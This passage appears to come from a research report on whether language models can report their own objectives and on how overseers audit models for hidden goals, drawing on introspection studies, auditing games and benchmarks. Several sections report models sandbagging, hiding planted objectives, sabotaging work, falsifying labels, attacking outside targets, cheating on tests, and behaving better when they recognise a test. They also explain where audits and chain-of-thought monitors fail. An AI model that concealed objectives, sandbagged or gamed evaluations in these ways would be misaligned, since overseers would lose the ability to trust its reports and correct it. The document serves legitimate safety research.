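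Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, ran three of these tasks on open models, changing very few weights in a single layer. The risk-seeking model described its behaviour correctly in all of its answers, and a model trained to write insecure code did so in 85%. Models trained to manoeuvre a person into saying a secret word answered correctly 66% of the time when the word was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring".

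Adding one fixed vector to a model's activations produced about the same rates, which suggests a simple explanation for some self-reports. A vector that pushes a model towards risk may make it both choose the risky lottery and answer "risk" when asked which it prefers, without the model examining its own choices. Vectors from the risk task had little effect on reports about code, and vice versa, so there was no sign that a model has a general ability to describe itself.

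Plunkett and colleagues set a harder test, in which models had to report quantities. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and they assigned each character a random weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights in the training data.

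The researchers then estimated the weights the models had actually learned from 5,000 new choices. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it weighted each attribute. The models couldn't look back at their choices, and common sense was little help in guessing the weights. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The table shows the correlations between the estimated and reported weights.

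| Weights compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Target weights and learned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Learned weights and the model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Learned weights and reports from the model before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Learned weights and the model's reports after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Here the target weights correspond to the training objective, the learned weights to the disposition, and the reports to the statements. GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights it used. For the last row, the models trained on correct reports for half of the characters and then answered questions about the other half, so they had learned something about reporting in general.

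These results show that a learned agent can sometimes describe what training has done to it. But Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected, because fine-tuning may have instilled the reports along with the choices. The preferences also belonged to fictional characters, and each applied to only one kind of choice. Such preferences are easier to report than a goal that nobody has specified and that affects all of a model's behaviour.

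### Internal access or a good guess

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made an early argument for internal access in *Looking Inward*. They trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, and found that the models predicted these properties better than other models trained on the same data. However, a model might do this by working out its answer and then describing it, which would require access to its own computation but would not reveal why it answers as it does.

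In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) of Anthropic tested directly whether a model can access its own internal states. He recorded a model's activations as it prepared to talk about a word such as "bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the resulting vector to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. The production models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injecting the same vectors didn't make the model say yes to unrelated questions.

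Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept at most 14% of the time at any layer. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". The models seemed to detect that something was unusual, usually without identifying it. Injection also produced some false claims. At one setting, Qwen reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, although it reported injected thoughts more often.

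Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought here too. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a third answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injected thought.

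The same researchers re-examined experiments in which models had learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input words did as well as the models or better. When the labels had no connection to the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label. The models' earlier success therefore didn't require access to their activations.

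Other evidence is more favourable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds that models detect injections through computations spread across many directions in the activations, which counts against the simplest explanations. It also reports that removing the directions that cause refusals improves detection by about 50%, so models may detect more than they normally report. But the effect of the prompt is hard to predict. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving Llama-70B a document about introspection cut its accuracy from 75% to 38%, while a similar document helped a Qwen model.

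In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran many of these experiments on a wide range of models. He called the results "fairly messy" and concluded that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection. He added that outsiders cannot test the most plausible candidates because they lack the necessary access to the leading companies' models.

Even a perfect score at noticing injected concepts would not show that a model can report its objectives. An injected concept is present in the activations when the model answers, but a tendency to mislead users under pressure may have no effect on the activations until such a situation arises.

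### Predicting one's own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar tested such tendencies with nine evaluations, which covered behaviours including discrimination, lying under pressure and exploiting flaws in a test. One evaluation measured, for each of many academic subjects, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The researchers asked each model to predict these rates and correlated its predictions with its behaviour. They used nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and ran these three with and without reasoning.

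The important control was to ask the same question about "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the average correlation with the tested model's behaviour.

| Information in the question | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

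Averaging several answers removes some of their noise, which gives the last column an advantage, but a fairer comparison led to nearly the same conclusion. Individual models' predictions from the exact questions correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models. Averaging the measured behaviour of other models, without asking any model for a prediction, gave a correlation of 0.53.

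The predictions therefore seem to come mostly from general knowledge of AI assistants. They contained a little information that other models' behaviour didn't supply, with a partial correlation of 0.12. The frontier models were not detectably better at predicting themselves, though the uncertainty is too large to rule out a small improvement.

More recent models have similar gaps. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, December 2026) reports quick experiments in which frontier models could identify their model family but not their version or size class. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own capabilities. Letting models test themselves with coding tools hardly changed their estimates.

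These results seem to conflict with what Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) found in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models first on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models harmful in many unrelated conversations, and then on correct versions of the same material. Across 15 model versions, self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 with measured harmfulness.

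The results probably differ because Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of a model before and after a large change in its behaviour, while Blandfort and Pawar compared one model across situations. A self-report might therefore show that training has gone badly wrong without showing where the model will misbehave. Whatever made the harmful versions give harmful advice may also have made them call themselves evil. Such a rating can still be good evidence that training went wrong, even if the model has no insight into itself.

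### Training models to report truthfully

A model may have information about its objective and still not disclose it. Li (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to admit occasional factual mistakes when asked. This training made the models much more willing to admit that they were pursuing a hidden objective. Questioning them detected hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98 (1 means no misses and no false alarms), compared with 0 for models without the training, which lied. However, the hidden objectives were instructions in the prompt, so the models had already observed them and only had to report them honestly.

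OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a related method. After its main answer, a model writes a confession, which training scores only for honesty. Admitting to cheating on a test raises the confession's score and doesn't lower the answer's score. This removes one reason to lie, but the confession is about what the model has just done, which is easier to check than a goal it might have.

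Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to elicit information present only in a model's weights. They made hundreds of versions of a language model, each with a known implanted behaviour. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, to make every version describe its own behaviour. An overseer can attach the adapter to a new version of the same model. On a benchmark of 56 models trained to conceal a behaviour, an investigating agent with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

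A model can report some of its dispositions without reporting the objective behind them. In one test, the researchers used a model that had learned to exploit dozens of biases in a reward model, the network that supplies the training score. The model reported 16 of 52 such behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it, but its reports never mentioned the aim that connected them all, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

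The adapters also produce many false alarms, often by describing behaviours from their own training set. They are less likely to report behaviours that the original model already had when the adapter was trained. For two such behaviours, the rate of correct reports fell from about 24% to 9%.

Training can also change what the model is supposed to report. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, the models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but the behaviour itself changed, so the predictions partly described the model as it had been before. This is a dual effect, because the action that makes the observation more informative also changes the hidden state. If the training is confined to an adapter, an overseer can remove it after the questioning and recover the original model, but the answers will have come from a slightly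 different system.

### A self-report in the overseer's filter

An overseer doesn't need to settle whether models introspect in order to use their reports. A filter needs only the probability of each report under each possible objective. Suppose a model has the intended goal with probability 0.8 and a different goal with probability 0.2, and it claims to have the intended one. If reports are correct 80% of the time whatever the goal, then

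P(intended | claims intended) = (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94

Now suppose that accuracy depends on the goal. A model with the intended goal reports it correctly 97.5% of the time, but a model with the different goal admits it only 10% of the time. Average accuracy is still 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 80%, but

P(intended | claims intended) = (0.8 × 0.975) / (0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.81

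The same claim is now almost uninformative. An overseer who knew only the average accuracy would think the claim had lowered the probability of a different goal from 20% to 6%, when it had hardly changed it. An admission raises that probability to 50% in both cases, but the overseer would hear one from 32% of models in the first case and only 4% in the second.

The accuracy of a model's self-report could depend on its goal because a model with a different goal deliberately hides it, as in the pooling equilibrium of the previous section. It could also depend on the goal without any intent to deceive. If every model described itself as a typical well-behaved assistant, only those with the intended goal would be right. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that this is a realistic concern. On average, models' estimates of their own rates of harmful behaviour were 0.15 lower than their estimates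 for AI agents in general.

The size of the understatement seems to vary, so an overseer probably could not correct for it by adding back a fixed amount. In Vaugrante and colleagues' experiment, retraining the trivia models on correct answers reduced their measured harmfulness by about 40%, from 0.71 to 0.43, but their self-rated harmfulness fell by more than three quarters, from 0.62 to 0.14. An overseer who had learned from the harmful versions how to interpret the ratings would have been too optimistic about the retrained ones.

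Asking again helps only if the errors are independent. In the first example, three independent claims would raise the probability of the intended goal from 0.8 to 0.996. If a model that misreports once always misreports, the probability stays at 0.94 after the first claim, however many times the model repeats it. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' predictions about themselves were consistent when they repeated the questions, so models' errors may be closer to this second case. If so, the hidden state has to include the model's reliability as a reporter as well as its goal.

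Shenoy and colleagues' results provide a rough observation model for one behaviour, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). With an adapter attached, two sandbagging models described sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that didn't sandbag. One such answer would raise the probability that a model is sandbagging from a prior of 10% to about 19%. These rates come from only two sandbagging models, whose behaviour the researchers already knew. A model that acquired its objective in some other way might report it at a different rate, and the overseer could not measure that rate without already knowing the objective.

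## An overseer auditing a language model for a hidden objective

An alignment audit is a search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. Auditors can question the model, watch how it acts, read its reasoning, inspect its activations or retrain it. Leading developers now audit their models before release.

### Audits of current models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several audits of Astra. In the largest, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, had Astra produce that turn, and used another model to simulate the results of any tools Astra called. A monitor read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while it works. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It never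 flagged an action as part of a broader misaligned plan, which would have been the clearest sign of a hidden objective.

The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the task, such as attacking open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. In separate tests, the institute found no unprompted sabotage of AI safety research.

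Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test the model Astra. In one test, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period.

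Astra's chain of thought was also less useful to a monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI found that it was shorter and often omitted evidence the monitor would need. A lack of incriminating reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than it used to be.

Some auditors examine the network's internal activity. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware at the time that they were transgressive. An overseer who saw only the actions might have taken them for mistakes.

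### Testing auditors with a planted objective

Nobody knows for certain what objectives Astra has, so audits of Astra can't show how often the audit methods miss a hidden objective. Researchers measure this with auditing games, in which they train a model to have a hidden behaviour and ask auditors who don't know the behaviour to find it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential game of this kind from 2025. Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its developers didn't intend, and trained it to conceal this objective. Three of four teams of human auditors discovered it.

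Anthropic later tested its own pre-release audit in a similar way. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting files, but did not train them to hide it from auditors. They also included two benign versions in the test. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a human auditor then had two hours to review the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly.

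The automated agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had also recorded clear sabotage by the other two, and even statements of intent, but these were hard to spot among thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The human auditor found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

A filter would keep such evidence, which averaging can hide. Suppose a saboteur openly states its intent in one conversation in 500, and a benign model produces something similar in one in 10,000. Four such statements in 2,100 conversations are about 3,000 times as likely from a saboteur as from a benign model. But if each of these four conversations scores 10 for misbehaviour instead of a typical 2, they raise the average by only 0.015. With a standard deviation of 2 between conversations, that is about a third of the average's standard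 error.

Auditors did much worse when the designers of the game tried to defeat them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on some tests. A second team spent up to 160 person-hours examining the models' answers and activations, but classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three benign ones, which had harmless quirks that looked suspicious.

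The auditors then got up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. They classified two of the five correctly, which was still worse than chance. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved benign models too. An overseer could therefore remove sandbagging with this method more reliably than detect it.

### Comparing tools on 56 models

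A game with human auditors is hard to repeat, because they can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a benchmark of 56 models and had an AI agent investigate them. The models have 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers implanted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. They trained some versions on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents that described it, a method inspired by Marks and colleagues. They then trained every version not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method.

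The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. After questioning a model, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The table shows some of the 13 sets.

| Tools besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Model continues raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
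| Model continues an answer already begun for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's activations. But without the helper model, they did no better than ordinary conversation, partly because the investigator rarely used them well. The investigator never tried raw-text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapters did about as well as the best of these tools on the same benchmark.

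How the researchers trained a model mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Raw-text continuation exposed more than 80% of the behaviours learned from documents, probably because it led the models to reproduce text like their training data. The hardest models had learned from conversations and received the stricter training against confession. On these models, the average success rate across all tools was 22%, and none of the tools beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

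Tools that inspect or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on document-trained models with the milder training, but lowered it by almost four points on models with the stricter training. One of these tools, a sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into features that people can interpret. In one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, it revealed features related to AI governance. The investigator found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with this tool and in 1 of 16 without it, but two of the helper-model tools found it in 15 of 16.

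Relevant evidence did not always lead the investigator to the right answer. In a model that cheated by hard-coding the answers to software tests, the autoencoder revealed features about programming competitions. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not find the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one.

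### What internal access adds

For two candidate objectives, an overseer with access to a model's internals can update the odds in two steps:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log[P₁(behaviour)/P₂(behaviour)] + log[P₁(internals | behaviour)/P₂(internals | behaviour)]

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the evidence under each objective. If both objectives lead to the same behaviour in every test, the behaviour term is zero, but the internal term may not be. Training data can also help by showing which objectives training could have rewarded.

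More information can't make an ideal filter's decisions worse on average, because the filter could always ignore it. In AuditBench, though, honesty steering made the investigator less successful. The steered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the investigator followed these leads. To weigh the confessions correctly, it would have needed to know how often steering produces a false one, which is part of the observation model.

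All 56 models in the benchmark have a hidden behaviour, so it supplies only half of an observation model: it measures how often the investigator finds a real problem, but not how often it reports one in a model without any. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden objective and an audit detects 58% of them. If the audit wrongly accuses 1% of the other models, an accusation raises the probability of a hidden objective to 87%. If it wrongly accuses 30%, the probability rises to 18%. A clean result lowers the probability to 4.5% in the first case and 6.3% in the second. The two games that included benign models had too few of them to show which case is more realistic.

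The experimenters also knew the correct answer for each model, so they could tell when an investigation had succeeded and adjust their tools on models with known behaviours. The overseer of a new model has neither the answer nor an agreed list of objectives to check, so a failed search can look the same as a search of a model with no hidden objective.

Planted behaviours may also be unrepresentative. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to plant them may leave clearer traces than an objective that develops gradually. But Taylor and colleagues note that their models may have been harder to catch than models that learn to sandbag by accident.

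### When the model recognises the test

Even a tested observation model can fail if the audited model detects that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors.

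These scores measure an ability, and they depend on the material. For example, transcripts of real use looked less like tests when certain Claude models had written the replies. The ability matters less if a model considers whether it is being tested only when prompted to, or doesn't act on its suspicion.

Recent models seem to do both at times. Anthropic's interpretability tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether the awareness improved or worsened the model's behaviour, or by how much.

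A small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In one environment with an opportunity to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt described the environment as a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same change barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without the description and 53% with it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) calls the result very tentative because the research took only a couple of days.

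Other studies have found weaker effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two of them. In a 2025 study, only 5 of 25 models showed a compliance gap of more than 1%, and in a 2026 study, models' stated awareness of being tested had little influence on their behaviour. OpenAI also repeated its comparison of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol after removing every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still received 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour, so awareness that appears in the reasoning doesn't explain its improvement.

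Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute noticed that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated. If Astra attacked outside targets only when it correctly believed they were not real, the test would overstate the danger. An overseer who doesn't know the direction of the bias can't correct for it by always assuming that real behaviour is worse.

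Replaying real tasks makes tests more realistic, but a model may still recognize that it is being tested. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When a judge model had to pick the real version from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, whereas a perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time.

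How much evidence the overseer loses depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 independent runs. By a standard statistical rule, the overseer can be 95% confident that its rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3%. If the model recognised half of the runs as tests and the overseer discards those, the limit rises only to about 0.6%. But the overseer may not know which runs to discard, because a model's output doesn't always show that it recognised a test. And if a model with a hidden objective recognises exactly those tests in which the objective would matter, the remaining runs provide no evidence about the objective, as in the pooling equilibrium.

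### Release, restrict or test again

Suppose a model has either the intended objective, a minor flaw such as flattering users, or a harmful hidden objective. After an audit, the overseer has to decide whether to release the model or restrict it to a small group under close monitoring.

Two audits might both leave a 90% probability that the model has the intended objective. The remaining 10% is 8% for a minor flaw and 2% for a harmful objective under belief A, and 9.9% and 0.1% under belief B. The table gives the loss from each choice in arbitrary units.

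| Choice | Intended objective | Minor flaw | Harmful objective | Expected cost, belief A | Expected cost, belief B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 20.8 | 2.0 |
| Restrict | 5 | 6 | 100 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Test again, then choose | – | – | – | 4.9 | 2.3 |

The last row assumes a test that flags 95% of models with a harmful objective, wrongly flags 5% of the others, and causes a delay counted as a loss of 1. The overseer restricts a flagged model and releases one that passes.

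The best choice is to release the model immediately under belief B and to test it again under belief A, even though both beliefs assign the same probability to the same most likely objective. An overseer who treated that objective as certain would release the model in both cases. Under belief A, the expected loss from releasing it would be about four times that from testing again, almost entirely because of the 2% chance of a harmful objective.

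The best choice also depends on the quality of the next test. With belief A, another test is worth running only if it detects at least about 84% of harmful objectives. If it detected 58%, the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench's table, the overseer would restrict the model even after a clean result, so the test would have no benefit. The same would happen if harmful models usually recognised the test and passed it. In either case, the best choice is to restrict the model without testing further, although the belief about its objective hasn't changed.

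Such a calculation requires probabilities, and Treutlein and colleagues' auditor reported them along with its verdicts. The auditor gave each saboteur a probability of sabotage above 97% and wrote, "Would try hard to block broad deployment." It gave the benign models probabilities below 50%, but found warning signs that it would have followed up in a real audit.

Developers' actual decisions also reflect how uncertain they are. In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests, but still released the models.

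An overseer can restrict a model in several ways. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that the company offers to everyone with strong safeguards, and with fewer safeguards to organisations that apply for access. This arrangement mainly addresses misuse by people, but an overseer worried about a model's objective could limit access in a similar way. OpenAI released Astra broadly but monitors all of the model's tool use for signs of misalignment. Such monitoring gives the overseer evidence from real use, which can help it revise the decision if the model's mistakes are still reversible.
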